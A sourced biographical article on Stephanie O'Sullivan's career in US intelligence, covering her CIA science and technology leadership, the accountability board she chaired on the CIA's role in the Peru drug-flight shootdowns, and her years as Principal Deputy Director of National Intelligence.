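# Stephanie O'Sullivan: career from CIA science and technology to Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence

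## From engineering to the head of science and technology at the CIA, 1982–2009

Stephanie O'Sullivan, born in 1959, is an American engineer who spent most of her career in US intelligence. She headed the science and technology directorate of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for about four years, then managed the agency day to day, and from February 2011 to January 2017 was second in command of US intelligence as a whole. Since 2017 she has worked as an independent business consultant, according to the shipbuilder HII's *Stephanie L. O'Sullivan*. Much of her government work remains secret. The public record of her career before 2011 is mostly official biographies, a few interviews and the papers she filed with the Senate for her 2011 confirmation, so much of it is her own account.

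The Intelligence Community (IC) consists of the US government's intelligence agencies. There were 16 when O'Sullivan testified in 2011, and there are 18 today. Most belong to a larger department. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs spy satellites, are part of the Department of Defense. The CIA is not part of any department. It recruits human sources abroad, analyses intelligence from all the agencies and carries out covert action when the president orders it.

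Before 2005 the head of the CIA was also the president's chief intelligence adviser and, largely in name, the manager of all the other intelligence agencies. Congress removed those two roles in a law of December 2004, after the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. The law provided for a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) with "substantial authorities" over the national effort (Best, 2006, *Intelligence Issues for Congress*). The DNI has a separate staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In her written answers to senators, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Prehearing Questions for Stephanie O'Sullivan*, O'Sullivan wrote that the DNI gives the agencies budget guidance, presents their joint budget to Congress, approves transfers of money between programmes and can sometimes move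 staff. She thought the DNI should leave daily operations to the agencies.

The CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology (DS&T) develops and uses technology to collect and analyse intelligence. The agency's own history, *Where Anything Is Possible* (2024), traces the idea to a panel of scientists and industrialists who advised President Eisenhower in 1954. A first attempt, the Directorate of Research of 1962, failed when the CIA's operational and analytical directorates resisted handing over their scientific work. The CIA created the DS&T on 6 August 1963. By then the agency had the U-2 spy plane and CORONA, the first photographic reconnaissance satellites. In 1974 the directorate tried to recover a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship disguised as a deep-sea mining vessel. Its engineers work alongside case officers, who recruit and handle agents, so the directorate runs operations as well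 as laboratories. The CIA discloses almost nothing about the directorate's present work.

### From Missouri to the CIA

O'Sullivan has traced her interest in engineering to an uncle who designed bridges over the Mississippi. She came from Cape Girardeau, Missouri, grew up outside St Louis and studied civil engineering at the University of Missouri-Rolla, now Missouri University of Science and Technology, from September 1978 to May 1982. Her parents had moved onto a sailing boat at Annapolis, Maryland, and she joined them there while she looked for work. She answered a vague newspaper advertisement for an "ocean engineer". She told the interviewer in Trajectory's *Not on My Watch* (2016) that she thought she qualified because she was an engineer and lived on a boat. She found out only after applying that the company worked for the intelligence agencies. Missouri S&T Magazine's *Stephanie O'Sullivan*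 (2018) identifies the company as TRW, a defence contractor that is now part of Northrop Grumman.

Neither account dates the advertisement. The dates in the table come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees*, which O'Sullivan filled in for her confirmation. According to the form, she spent about seven months between university and TRW as a programmer and researcher in Annapolis, for an employer she listed only as ADRI. The advertisement therefore probably dates from late 1982 rather than the weeks after her graduation.

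| Dates | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| May–December 1982 | ADRI | Software programmer and researcher |
| January 1983–July 1989 | TRW | Member of technical staff |
| July 1989–May 1995 | Office of Naval Intelligence | Project manager |
| July 1995–April 1998 | CIA | Systems engineer |
| April–November 1998 | CIA | Chief, systems engineering staff |
| November 1998–January 2001 | CIA | Deputy director, systems development programme |
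| January 2001–August 2002 | CIA | Deputy director, advanced technologies and programmes |
| August 2002–July 2003 | CIA | Director, advanced technologies and programmes |
| July 2003–December 2005 | CIA | Deputy director, science and technology |
| December 2005–December 2009 | CIA | Director, science and technology |

The dates of her early jobs are much better documented than the work she did. At TRW she oversaw "a series of sensitive projects", according to the CIA (2005), which did not name them. She told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that she led research on autonomous systems, communications and power sources at the Office of Naval Intelligence, the US Navy's intelligence agency. She did not say what the systems were for or whether the Navy ever used them. She also told the senators that TRW had taught her how hard it is for contractors to work out what the government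 wants. Her naval research had convinced her that steady spending on research lowers the risk of buying a large system later, a view she would repeat in her answers on policy.

Her questionnaire is the only dated source for her career steps inside the CIA between 1995 and 2003. In a CIA (2009) profile, part of a series on women in leadership, she said she picked jobs to learn something new or to work for somebody she could learn from. She also recalled being the only woman in an audience of 500 at an engineering conference in the early 1980s. The conference was dull and men kept slipping out, but she stayed because everyone would have noticed her leaving.

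The date she took over the directorate is slightly uncertain. The CIA announced on 12 August 2005 that its director, Porter Goss, had selected her as Deputy Director for Science and Technology, then the title of the directorate's head. Her own list gives December as her start as Director. The later date may mark the formal start, or only a change of title. The dates for her previous post also differ by a month: the agency gave June 2003 as the start, and she gave July.

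O'Sullivan also disclosed two complaints from these years to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In February 2002 an employee accused her of creating a hostile work environment. By her account, the CIA's internal investigators found no cause, and a judge disposed of the case without a hearing in November 2004. In 2003 the CIA's inspector general received a complaint that she had favoured a company started by one of her former managers. She wrote that he dropped it after an initial inquiry.

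### Getting technology into use

Her official biography, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Stephanie O'Sullivan*, describes her work in the directorate before she led it as systems acquisition (specifying, contracting for and testing large technical systems) and research and development in fields "from power sources to biotechnology". O'Sullivan added in the questionnaire that she had supplied technical tools for human spying. She had also delivered systems that intercept signals, take images or pick up other physical traces of a target, and managed their field operations. As head of the directorate she was responsible for all of this work, for forecasting which technologies the agency would need, and for deciding where long-term research money should go. The CIA gave her its Director's Award in 2004, 2005 and 2009. In December 2008 she also became chair of a board judging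 officers' conduct in an anti-drug programme in Peru.

No public source names a device or system that O'Sullivan built or bought, but the general stages of such work are public. Congress set up a twelve-member commission, which included O'Sullivan, to review the agencies' research, and the *Report of the National Commission* (2013) includes a glossary of the stages. Research produces new knowledge, and development turns it into a sensor, a device or an analytical tool. Acquisition, the purchase of a finished system, usually counts as a separate activity with separate funding. After that, the agency fields the system and officers use it.

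The difficult step is moving from development to acquisition. If an agency orders a satellite designed around a sensor that does not yet work, and the sensor is late, the whole satellite is delayed while the contractors still have to be paid. In May 2010, after O'Sullivan had left the directorate, the DNI introduced checks for the largest purchases, which she later described to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. ODNI's cost analysts estimate whether the community can afford the system, and the managers responsible for the mission judge whether it would be useful. Reviewers assess whether the technology is mature enough, and the agency has to compare alternatives before "Milestone B", when full development begins. By early 2011, 12 new programmes and 16 older ones had gone through the process.

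In the same set of answers, O'Sullivan said the agencies should pay for research into capabilities that are intrinsic to intelligence or that hardly anyone else is developing. Where they are small customers in a large market, she thought they should use what others had already paid for. She wanted the research done early, so that a technology had matured before a major system depended on it. She also wanted promising results to reach users faster, and the universities and companies that work with the agencies to have stable funding.

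The case for relying on others is that an agency that tried to invent everything itself would now fall behind. When the United States set up its intelligence agencies, most research and development took place inside the country, and the federal government paid for most of that. *The R&D Future of Intelligence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most of it now happens abroad and that businesses and other private sources pay for most of the American share.

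O'Sullivan named three channels through which the CIA had widened its research base while its research budget was tight. The first, In-Q-Tel, is a private non-profit venture capital firm that invests in companies on behalf of the intelligence agencies. The second, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), is a research organisation within ODNI that serves the whole community. The third was a postdoctoral programme, which she named but did not describe. The National Commission found, however, that security and procurement rules often discouraged small, innovative firms from working with the agencies, or shut them out altogether. It also held that the United States had to keep its own research base in some fields, including cryptography, whatever the market was doing. O'Sullivan had described the problem as deciding "where to lead and where to follow".

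She listed six fields as critical: data analytics, quantum information science, cybersecurity, computational linguistics (the processing of human language by computer), neuroscience and biometrics (the identification of people by physical traits). She did not say which of them the agencies should lead in. She also did not name artificial intelligence, although two of the six fields overlap with it. Two years later, the commission's longer list included artificial intelligence for autonomous systems and robotics, along with quantum information processing and the analysis of very large data sets.

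### Had research at the CIA improved?

The senators asked O'Sullivan to explain her record of improving the management of science and technology at the CIA. In a written reply that gave no figures or examples, she said research there had "improved substantially" over the past several years, mainly because of the quality of the staff and the leadership's emphasis on scientific excellence. She added that more advanced technology had passed from research into operations, and that the directorate had closed gaps in collection, broken down internal barriers and recruited a more diverse workforce.

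Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists (2011), was unconvinced. He contrasted her "upbeat assertion" with a 2006 report by the Intelligence Science Board, which independently advised the DNI on science. The board had found that innovation in the Intelligence Community was hobbled and that the problem was close to "critical levels". Aftergood noted that O'Sullivan had not named any of the new capabilities. He added drily that he trusted they did not include a contractor's intelligence technology at the centre of a fraud scandal then in the newspapers, though he offered no evidence that they did.

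Aftergood was right about the missing specifics, but the 2006 report is weak evidence against O'Sullivan. It concerned the whole intelligence community, not the CIA in particular, and it dates from November 2006, when she had led the directorate for little more than a year. She was describing a change over several years up to 2011, so a poor state of affairs in 2006 is compatible with a marked improvement afterwards. Six weeks earlier, again for the Federation of American Scientists, Aftergood himself had called the report largely derivative and mostly lacking in original analysis. The report had endorsed the creation of IARPA, which the government did create, and O'Sullivan counted IARPA among the reasons for the improvement.

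Later reviews were more critical of the intelligence community. The National Commission, which included O'Sullivan, concluded in 2013 that the agencies planned their research inadequately, had spent a decade on the immediate needs of the military and, "with few exceptions", did not adapt quickly to new technology. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) reported that parts of the community were still poorly set up to use outside science. These findings count against any broad claim that intelligence research succeeded. But they don't assess the CIA separately, and one directorate could have been well run even if the community as a whole was badly coordinated.

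The best support for O'Sullivan from outside the agency came from Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and had access to secret material. At the confirmation hearing, which the committee published as *Nomination of Stephanie O'Sullivan to Be Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (2011), Feinstein said that almost everything in this area was highly classified, but that the committee had looked into several of the programmes and found them at the cutting edge of science. Her assessment carries some weight because few outsiders could see the programmes at all. But it covers only those the committee chose to examine, and a scientifically advanced programme can still be of little use to an officer in the field.

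Settling the question would require knowing how many research projects the CIA began before and after O'Sullivan took over, what they cost, how many came into use and what intelligence they produced. None of that is public. Even people with clearances might struggle to compile it, since the National Commission found that agencies had difficulty accounting for their existing and planned research, partly because some of the money was in the budgets of other activities. The senators had invited O'Sullivan to supplement her answer with a classified one, but it is not publicly known whether she did.

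## Running the CIA day to day and judging the Peru shootdown programme, 2008–2011

In December 2009 O'Sullivan left the science directorate to become Associate Deputy Director of the CIA, a post she held until February 2011. The agency's second in command was the Deputy Director, a job Michael Morell took up in May 2010, according to the CIA's *2010 Press Releases & Statements* (2010). The CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008) illustrates how the two jobs differed. It recommended that the Deputy Director review who commanded covert and lethal operations, and that the Associate Deputy Director write rules for how the agency investigates its own failures.

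At O'Sullivan's 2011 hearing before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Dianne Feinstein compared the post to that of a chief operating officer and said O'Sullivan had put CIA Director Leon Panetta's objectives into action. O'Sullivan wrote that she had also done longer-term planning, such as preparing future leaders and matching the budget to intelligence priorities. She told the senators that her duties had not included briefing the president in person.

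O'Sullivan's most specific duty on record as Associate Deputy Director was correcting "material weaknesses" in the CIA's accounts, meaning gaps in financial controls serious enough to let a large error through. The CIA assigned this duty to her post after a 2010 law, though the chief financial officer produced the accounts. In her written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, she listed problems the agency had closed or worked on in the past year, including missing paperwork for vouchers, the tracking of assets and the counting of contractors. The CIA had still not earned the clean audit opinion that the National Reconnaissance Office received in 2010.

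The committee was unhappy about the use of contractors. Feinstein said they cost roughly 70 per cent more per position than government staff, and that some did work the law reserves for officials. O'Sullivan defended hiring them for a "surge" in an emergency, but she thought the agencies should check regularly that contracts were not continuing "out of inertia". She wrote that only officials should allocate resources, set priorities or interpret policy. When Feinstein asked her to look at reducing the number of contractors, she replied that she already had experience of doing that. She gave no figures, and the totals are classified.

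### The Airbridge Denial Program

The best-documented case of O'Sullivan's judgment began a year before her promotion and concerned a programme in which she had played no part. From 1995 to 2001 the CIA helped the Peruvian air force intercept light aircraft suspected of carrying coca paste, the raw material of cocaine, to Colombia. Peru's fighters had no radar and could find a target only by sight, so American tracker planes found the targets and relayed communications.

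An earlier version of this help had stopped in 1994 over a legal problem. The Justice Department concluded that Americans who helped another country shoot down civil aircraft could face criminal charges. Congress then granted them immunity, provided the president determined that drug flights gravely threatened the country's security and that it had procedures to protect innocent people. President Clinton did so for Peru in December 1994. A memorandum attached to his decision set out the procedures:

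1. The air force tries to identify the plane, by checking flight plans and calling it on the radio.
2. If that fails, a fighter goes up to inspect it, tries the radio again and uses internationally recognised visual signals, such as rocking its wings, to order it to land.
3. If the pilot ignores the signals, the fighter may fire warning shots, with a senior commander's permission.
4. With further permission, it may fire to disable the plane and, as a last resort, shoot it down.

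CIA officers had to monitor these steps and report any departure from them. If they reported one, the US government had to reconsider whether Peru's safeguards were adequate.

On 20 April 2001 the crew of a CIA surveillance aircraft mistook a missionary family's floatplane for a drug smuggler's, according to The Tech's *Key Data Held Back in Inquiry, According to C.I.A. Investigation* (2008). The family was flying home from Brazil to Iquitos, Peru. A Peruvian fighter opened fire, killing Veronica Bowers and her infant daughter Charity and wounding the pilot, Kevin Donaldson. Bowers's husband and son survived. Salon's *CIA releases report on 2001 plane shootdown over Peru* (2010) reported the Inspector General's conclusion that the Peruvian military had ignored CIA objections before firing.

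The floatplane was the fifteenth aircraft that Peru had shot down with American help since 1995. Peruvian jets had forced another 23 to land. CBS News reported in 2008 that most of the 15 had crashed in the jungle and that nobody had examined the wreckage for drugs, so the number of other innocent people killed is unknown.

### The Inspector General's findings

John Helgerson, the Inspector General, completed his report on 25 August 2008. His investigators had conducted more than 200 interviews and watched videotapes of 14 of the 15 shootdowns. They found violations in every shootdown in which the CIA took part.

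| Required safeguard | Shootdowns in which it was missing, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Visual signals to the pilot | 15 |
| Enough time for the procedures and for a response | 10 |
| Identification by tail number or flight plan | 9 |
| Warning shots | 9 |

In six cases, less than two minutes passed between the first warning and permission to fire. Eleven of the 15 shootdowns took place in daylight, although many of the Americans involved said in their defence that most had happened at night, when visual signals were impossible.

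The reporting on the shootdowns was also poor. After all but one, CIA officers stated that the crews had followed the required procedures. The exception came in August 1997, when an officer at a Peruvian air base reported violations and headquarters passed the information to Congress. Headquarters also sent a team to Peru, but the team's report described the incident as a unique deviation in a sound programme. Two months later the same violations happened again, and nobody reported them.

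Helgerson, the CIA Inspector General, was just as critical of the agency's conduct after the missionaries' deaths. Within a month, an internal task force had gathered substantial evidence that the crews had never fully followed the procedures. The task force did not formally report this, on the advice of the agency's lawyers. Senior officers meanwhile told Congress, in almost a dozen briefings and hearings, that the shootdown was an aberration. The government mistakenly believed this when it paid the victims $8 million. Condoleezza Rice, the National Security Adviser, asked several times who had approved changes to the procedures, and Helgerson found no evidence that anyone at the CIA ever answered her.

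### How the board worked

In October 2004, during the criminal investigation, John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy head, assured the Justice Department that the agency would convene an accountability board whatever the prosecutors decided. He also promised "serious consequences" for anyone who had lied or knowingly misled. The department declined to prosecute in February 2005, in favour of discipline by the CIA.

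Nearly four years later, in November 2008, Pete Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, made parts of Helgerson's classified report public. The following month Director Michael Hayden asked O'Sullivan, who was still running the science directorate, to chair the board.

Under CIA rules, the disciplinary panel could punish an officer for a significant failure of professionalism or diligence without proving that the officer had committed a crime or lied. It could also hold managers responsible for conduct by their subordinates that the managers should have known about.

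O'Sullivan told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the board included people from outside the CIA and had unprecedented access to the Inspector General's records. Helgerson had asked for an aviator from outside the agency. He had also asked for independent legal advice, because the general counsel's office was under criticism, but the acting General Counsel, John Rizzo, objected to that. In her answers, O'Sullivan did not say whether the board had an outside aviator or independent legal advice.

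Helgerson had recommended nine officers for review. Because he had found that the problems dated from the start of the programme, the board expanded the review to everyone who had held a position of responsibility in it, a total of 23 people. It recommended penalties for 16 of them, some already retired, and Panetta accepted its recommendations in 2009.

Such boards can recommend anything up to dismissal. O'Sullivan listed the penalties as letters of reprimand and bans on promotions, awards and contracts. She said the more serious ones cost the officers significant money, but acknowledged that the CIA could do little to people who had already left. One officer stayed several years past retirement age, expecting the inquiry to clear their name, and then received a penalty.

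The heaviest penalties went to the officers who had written the careless reports to Congress or had been the first to review them. O'Sullivan explained that informing Congress was a "grave responsibility". The programme's design supports that choice, because Congress had granted immunity on condition that Peru's safeguards worked and depended on CIA officers to say whether they did. An accurate report in 1995 might have led to changes in the programme years before the Bowers family's flight.

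It is harder to judge whether the board held senior enough people accountable. Six days after O'Sullivan's hearing, MPR News published *At CIA, grave mistakes, then promotions* (2011), an Associated Press investigation describing a disciplinary system that took years, punished inconsistently and tended to spare senior managers. The Peru case did take years, but O'Sullivan's board widened the inquiry beyond the officers Helgerson had named, which a panel trying to protect colleagues would be unlikely to do. The CIA has not published the names and ranks of the 16, so outsiders cannot tell how many were senior.

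### Cover-up or carelessness?

O'Sullivan wrote that the board disagreed with Helgerson, whose view, as she summarised it, was that the reporting errors were deliberate and resulted from a widespread cover-up. The board found "incomplete, hurried and sloppy reporting" but no evidence of a concerted cover-up. At the hearing, she said officers had asserted compliance with the procedures instead of documenting it in detail.

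Much of Helgerson's evidence is hard to explain as haste. Key officers told his investigators that they had understood the rules. Some had watched the tapes at the time and acknowledged obvious violations when investigators showed them the tapes again. A number of officers also had a motive, because they believed that a fresh look at the safeguards might have ended the programme. After the missionaries' deaths, an edit to the draft testimony of George Tenet, then head of the CIA, removed mention of the requirement for visual signals, and Tenet gave Congress an incomplete account. In early 2003 a CIA lawyer concluded that there were grounds for possible prosecution over false statements.

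Yet the same report contains evidence for the board's view. Some of the cables that claimed full compliance also recorded that the whole procedure had taken only a few minutes, which should have made any attentive reader doubt the claim. In 1999 officers signed written operating procedures that left out the visual signals, which would be odd if they were trying to hide the omission. One former programme manager told investigators that "we were floundering" over the signals and that nobody was conspiring to hide anything. Rizzo also defended the lawyers, arguing that they were entitled to work out a possible defence and put it to the prosecutors.

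The Justice Department's decision not to prosecute does little for either side, because it rested on the promise of internal discipline.

Some of the disagreement is over the word "concerted". Several officers could each have filed a report they knew to be false without agreeing on a plan, and the board's finding would still be correct. The board's explanation, carelessness, is more plausible for the routine reports from Peru than for what happened at headquarters after April 2001, when lawyers advised against a formal report and Rice's questions went unanswered. O'Sullivan addressed neither episode in her public answers. The difference between lying and carelessness also mattered for the penalties, since McLaughlin had promised serious consequences for people who lied.

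### Reactions and reforms

Hoekstra was the fiercest critic in Congress. The Christian Century reported that in 2008 he said the CIA had told his committee that officers had always followed the guidelines, "and that was a lie". The House committee had accepted the agency's account for a time. It refused to show Helgerson's investigators its transcripts, saying its own review had found the programme, as CIA officials described it, appropriate. The board's penalties did not satisfy Hoekstra. "If there's ever an example of justice delayed, justice denied, this is it," he said in ABC News' *'Justice Denied' in CIA Shootdown of Missionaries* (2010). That November, the CIA released a declassified version of the full report, and Salon quoted him praising Panetta.

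The family's view is less well recorded. When Hoekstra went public in 2008, Veronica's husband, Jim Bowers, had remarried and had recently been working as a missionary in Africa. The Christian Century could not reach him for comment.

Feinstein, who had joined the committee around the time of the shootdown, raised the case at O'Sullivan's hearing. She said it was "really untenable" that members had been misinformed, and asked whether O'Sullivan could assure them that it would never happen again. O'Sullivan promised only that the agency would do everything possible to give Congress complete reports instead of "assertions of fact". Feinstein thanked her for what she called painful work.

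By then the CIA had sped up the process for notifying Congress and begun training officers in what they must report. It had also started annual reviews of key programmes to make sure the officers running them knew the limits of their authority. Members of the Senate committee had pressed for a course on the lessons of the Peru case, and the agency had just taught it to managers for the first time. O'Sullivan offered no evidence about whether reporting had improved, and in February 2011 it was probably too early for any.

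These measures deal mainly with officers who don't know or don't follow the rules. Helgerson had also wanted to stop the agency from hiding its own findings. He recommended to the Associate Deputy Director that failed programmes be reviewed independently, without anyone who had helped run them, and that the final reports be available to outside bodies that needed them. O'Sullivan had been Associate Deputy Director for more than a year when she answered the senators. She did not mention such a policy, and it is unclear whether the CIA ever adopted one.

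## Second in command of US intelligence, 2011–2017

On 5 January 2011 President Obama nominated O'Sullivan as Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence (PDDNI). The post, the second-highest in US intelligence, had been vacant since August. James Clapper, the DNI, had recommended her. She testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 3 February, and the committee endorsed her unanimously on 15 February. Two days later the full Senate confirmed her without debate or objection, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Session* (2011). Her official biography gives 28 February as the date she took the oath.

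Feinstein hoped that a CIA veteran in the post would help end the disputes between the agency and ODNI, which went back to the creation of the DNI. One dispute was over the DNI's authority over chiefs of station, who run the CIA's posts abroad. Clapper's predecessor, Dennis Blair, had resigned in May 2010 at Obama's request. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Presidentially Appointed Senate Confirmed Officials (PAS)* (2021) notes that press reports listed this dispute among the possible reasons.

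O'Sullivan also wrote to the senators that the DNI needed no new legal powers for the time being, and that success depended perhaps most of all on the DNI's standing with the White House and with agency heads such as the director of the CIA. When Senator Ron Wyden asked how well the idea of a DNI was working, she had little room to answer critically, since she was a senior CIA manager applying to be Clapper's deputy. She replied that the CIA's senior managers were "fully on board" and that most of the early troubles were over.

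There is little public evidence on whether her appointment improved relations, but it did bring continuity. She served for almost six years, while the three Senate-confirmed PDDNIs before her served for about three years combined.

### How the job worked

By law the PDDNI assists the DNI, and exercises the DNI's powers when the DNI is absent or unable to serve, or when the post is vacant. O'Sullivan told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the DNI had also delegated to the PDDNI every power the law allowed him to delegate. Feinstein thought the DNI needed such a deputy because managing the agencies, running ODNI and advising the president were, "at minimum, two full time jobs".

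Clapper had reorganised ODNI in August 2010, soon after he became DNI. He abolished four deputy posts and created a single Deputy DNI for Intelligence Integration, who ranked third in the office. Robert Cardillo, formerly the Defense Intelligence Agency's deputy director for analysis, took the new post. He oversaw a group of National Intelligence Managers, each responsible for a country, region or subject. Each manager worked with specialists in analysis, collection and counterintelligence to draw up a strategy that identified what the agencies did not know, named the agency that would lead in finding out, and set deadlines.

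O'Sullivan (2011), in *Statement for the Record*, described her own role as chief operating officer, both of ODNI and of the Intelligence Community. She set out how Clapper had divided the work:

| | O'Sullivan | Cardillo |
|---|---|---|
| Inside ODNI | Management and oversight offices | Offices that integrate collection and analysis |
| Outside ODNI | The intelligence agencies, and the DNI's reporting duties | White House security staff and policymakers |

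The PDDNI also chaired the Deputy Executive Committee, where the agencies' deputy heads met. O'Sullivan expected to approve the requirements for the community's largest purchases, such as satellites, and to chair a new board overseeing its business computer systems. After leaving government, she co-chaired a task force that proposed making the PDDNI responsible for innovation as well.

The division was less clear in practice than in the table. Feinstein noticed that O'Sullivan's written answers made both deputies responsible for integration, and asked which of them would make sure the agencies shared information. O'Sullivan replied that Clapper had primary responsibility and both deputies would support him. "Now I'm confused," Feinstein said, and asked again. O'Sullivan said the task would "probably" fall to her, as she understood the structure of the office. She said Cardillo would identify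 gaps in intelligence, and she would oversee the trade-offs and changes the agencies had to make to close them.

The answer satisfied Feinstein, who said it was now clear and on the record. The two jobs still depended on each other. Cardillo's managers could find a gap, but closing it might mean moving money or satellite time from something else, and those decisions went through O'Sullivan's side of the office.

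### The senators' other questions

Several senators suspected that ODNI had grown too large. Saxby Chambliss, the committee's vice chairman, urged O'Sullivan to consider trimming it. She said she could not judge its size from outside. But she had written that more than half of the office consisted of services for the whole community, such as the National Counterterrorism Center, and that some of these could move to the agencies. Richard Burr asked whether ODNI needed so many analysts of its own. O'Sullivan defended them, saying that somebody had to combine the work of, for example, an imagery analyst with that of a specialist in intercepted communications.

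Feinstein mentioned a pledge to reduce the use of contractors by 5 per cent a year and called the figure trivial, but O'Sullivan did not commit to a larger cut. In her written answers, she wrote that the agencies were concentrating on long-term support jobs, where government staff cost less, and would replace contractors elsewhere if it made sense and saved money.

Leaks were a more urgent problem. During 2010 the website WikiLeaks had published secret military and diplomatic files that an army analyst had copied from a classified network. Since 2001 the agencies had been under pressure to share more, and Chambliss asked how they should now balance the "need to share" against the older rule that people see only what they need to know. O'Sullivan said the agencies had to do both, and listed three kinds of protection:

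- **Access:** deciding who may see which data.
- **System configuration:** setting up computers so that nobody can copy large amounts of data to a disc and walk out with it.
- **Audit and monitoring:** recording how people use their access and checking for suspicious behaviour.

She also wrote that the WikiLeaks problem went beyond removable discs and came down to the integrity of the people with access, and that any monitoring needed rules to protect privacy. Her list deals well with someone who copies files in bulk. Limits on access are harder to set, because agencies often cannot tell in advance which analyst will need which report. Limits that are too tight recreate the problem that the reforms after 2001 were supposed to solve.

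O'Sullivan spoke fairly openly about secrecy in general but was more guarded about keeping information from Congress. She supported publishing the total intelligence budget each year, and the Federation of American Scientists highlighted her disclosure that ODNI had begun a new effort in May 2010 to declassify imagery. The committee asked whether, in hindsight, it had been wise not to tell most of its members about the CIA's detention and interrogation programme and an NSA surveillance programme when they began. She replied that such restrictions should be extremely rare, but did not say whether those two had been justified.

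Her most difficult exchange was about the mass protests then under way in Egypt. Wyden asked when the agencies had first warned Obama that the protesters were likely to endanger President Hosni Mubarak's hold on power. O'Sullivan answered that the agencies had long considered the region's political stagnation untenable and had told policymakers so, but had not known what would set off a crisis. When Wyden said that was not his question, she said she could not give a date because she had not briefed the president herself.

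Wyden complained that his staff had told O'Sullivan the day before that he would ask. "Not in this detail, sir," she said. He called the lack of specifics unfortunate, and Chambliss asked her to send the committee a written timetable within ten days. O'Sullivan took responsibility for any shortfall in the answer.

The complaint was a fair criticism of her preparation but weak evidence about her judgment, since she had not been responsible for the warnings. The larger issue was whether the agencies had done more than predict trouble at some point. A president who has to decide what to do this week can make only limited use of a forecast that a government cannot last forever. Feinstein had opened the hearing by doubting that the agencies had met their obligations on Egypt.

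### Shared computing

In her 2016 interview with Trajectory, a magazine about imagery and mapping intelligence, O'Sullivan listed the projects she had championed, starting with the Intelligence Community Information Technology Enterprise (IC ITE), which she called "integration writ large". According to an article published by the CIA, the 2004 law had given the DNI and a chief information officer the authority to set common technical and security standards. ODNI put together IC ITE in 2012 to reduce inefficiency and bring in better technology, according to MeriTalk.

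Until then, each agency had built its own desktop software. Under IC ITE, one or two agencies would provide each service for all the others. Federal News Network's *How technology is changing the culture of the intelligence community* describes the division of work. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps, supplied a standard desktop with email and collaboration tools. The CIA and the National Security Agency led on cloud computing, which let all the agencies store and process data on shared computers. The National Reconnaissance Office designed the networks.

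Under the plan, each agency would no longer have to pay for its own version of everything, and an officer with the right permissions could find another agency's data without waiting for a copy. DVIDS's *Intel Officials Announce Community IT Enterprise Milestone* reports that Al Tarasiuk, the community's chief information officer, argued that agencies had previously had to choose between effectiveness, security and efficiency, but that cheaper cloud technology would let them have all three. The plan also made the controls O'Sullivan had described after WikiLeaks more important, since one careless or disloyal user of a shared system could reach more data.

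In August 2013 ODNI launched the programme's first services, including the desktop and a community cloud, for a few thousand users, according to Federal News Network's *Intel Community offers first glimpse of future IT tools, network*. The agencies began processing classified information in a commercial cloud the following year. At first ODNI had to persuade analysts to use it. But in August 2018 O'Sullivan's successor, Sue Gordon, said that "we can't keep people from putting data in the cloud", as FedTech's *Intelligence Community Sees a Surge in Cloud Use* (2018) reported.

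Other parts took longer. On 19 January 2017, as he was leaving office, Clapper signed a directive requiring each agency to make its information easy for the others to find and retrieve, with allowances for privacy law and agencies' particular needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). After Dan Coats succeeded him, an official told Federal News Network that the ten core services were "largely built" but that the agencies still had to make them more widely available.

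By 2019 ODNI was changing the design. John Sherman, then the community's chief information officer, announced a "second epoch" in which the agencies would run a federation of systems that could work together. In remarks published by the Defense Intelligence Agency, he praised the foundation his predecessors had laid, but said that what they had built would lose its relevance if it did not evolve. ODNI's *Cloud Computing Strategy* likewise called for several compatible commercial and government clouds. The change suggests that the original single-provider model had not suited every agency. The shared cloud clearly lasted, though, since ODNI (2024) still listed improving it among the aims of a technology plan.

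All of these judgments come from officials responsible for the programme. An independent audit would be better evidence, particularly on whether IC ITE saved money or helped analysts find things they would otherwise have missed, but no inspector general is known to have published one.

O'Sullivan's contribution is also hard to separate from other people's. Sherman credited Gordon "and her fellow deputies". Gordon was deputy head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency while O'Sullivan was PDDNI, so Sherman may have meant the group that met in O'Sullivan's committee. That would fit O'Sullivan's own account, but it does not show which decisions she made.

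### Satellites, joint postings and cyber threats

O'Sullivan wanted satellites to "tip and cue" one another. When one satellite detects something, such as a radio signal, it prompts another to look at the same place with a different sensor, such as a camera. The second satellite might show what kind of vehicle or ship was transmitting, but the target may move before that satellite passes overhead, so speed matters. O'Sullivan told Trajectory that the United States should run its satellites as one system. She linked the idea to activity-based intelligence, which looks for patterns in what people and objects do across many kinds of data. She predicted a "golden age" for intelligence from imagery and mapping. She did not say how far the work had progressed, and the details remain classified.

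Joint duty assignments, in which officers from one agency work temporarily at another, began before O'Sullivan's tenure. She called them a signature initiative of ODNI since its creation. When senators asked in 2011 how much of ODNI's staff should be on loan from the agencies, she wrote that such officers brought fresh ideas and technical skills, and built support for ODNI when they returned to their agencies. But she thought some work, such as managing the budget, needed permanent staff who would remember how earlier decisions had turned out.

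Her last example was the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which the Obama administration set up in 2015 to combine what the agencies knew about cyberattacks and share it across the government. Four years earlier, she had told senators that attackers had the advantage over defenders, and had written that this advantage would probably grow over the next five years.

The centre is the only project on her list that a later DNI has openly rejected. In August 2025 ODNI, then under Tulsi Gabbard, announced that it would fold the centre's core functions into other parts of the office, saving an estimated $10 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called the centre redundant because the National Intelligence Council, the community's senior analytical body, already monitored cyber threats and many other bodies coordinated cyber issues. Current and former officials told Defense One (2025)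 that the centre was critical for sharing information within the US government and with other governments.

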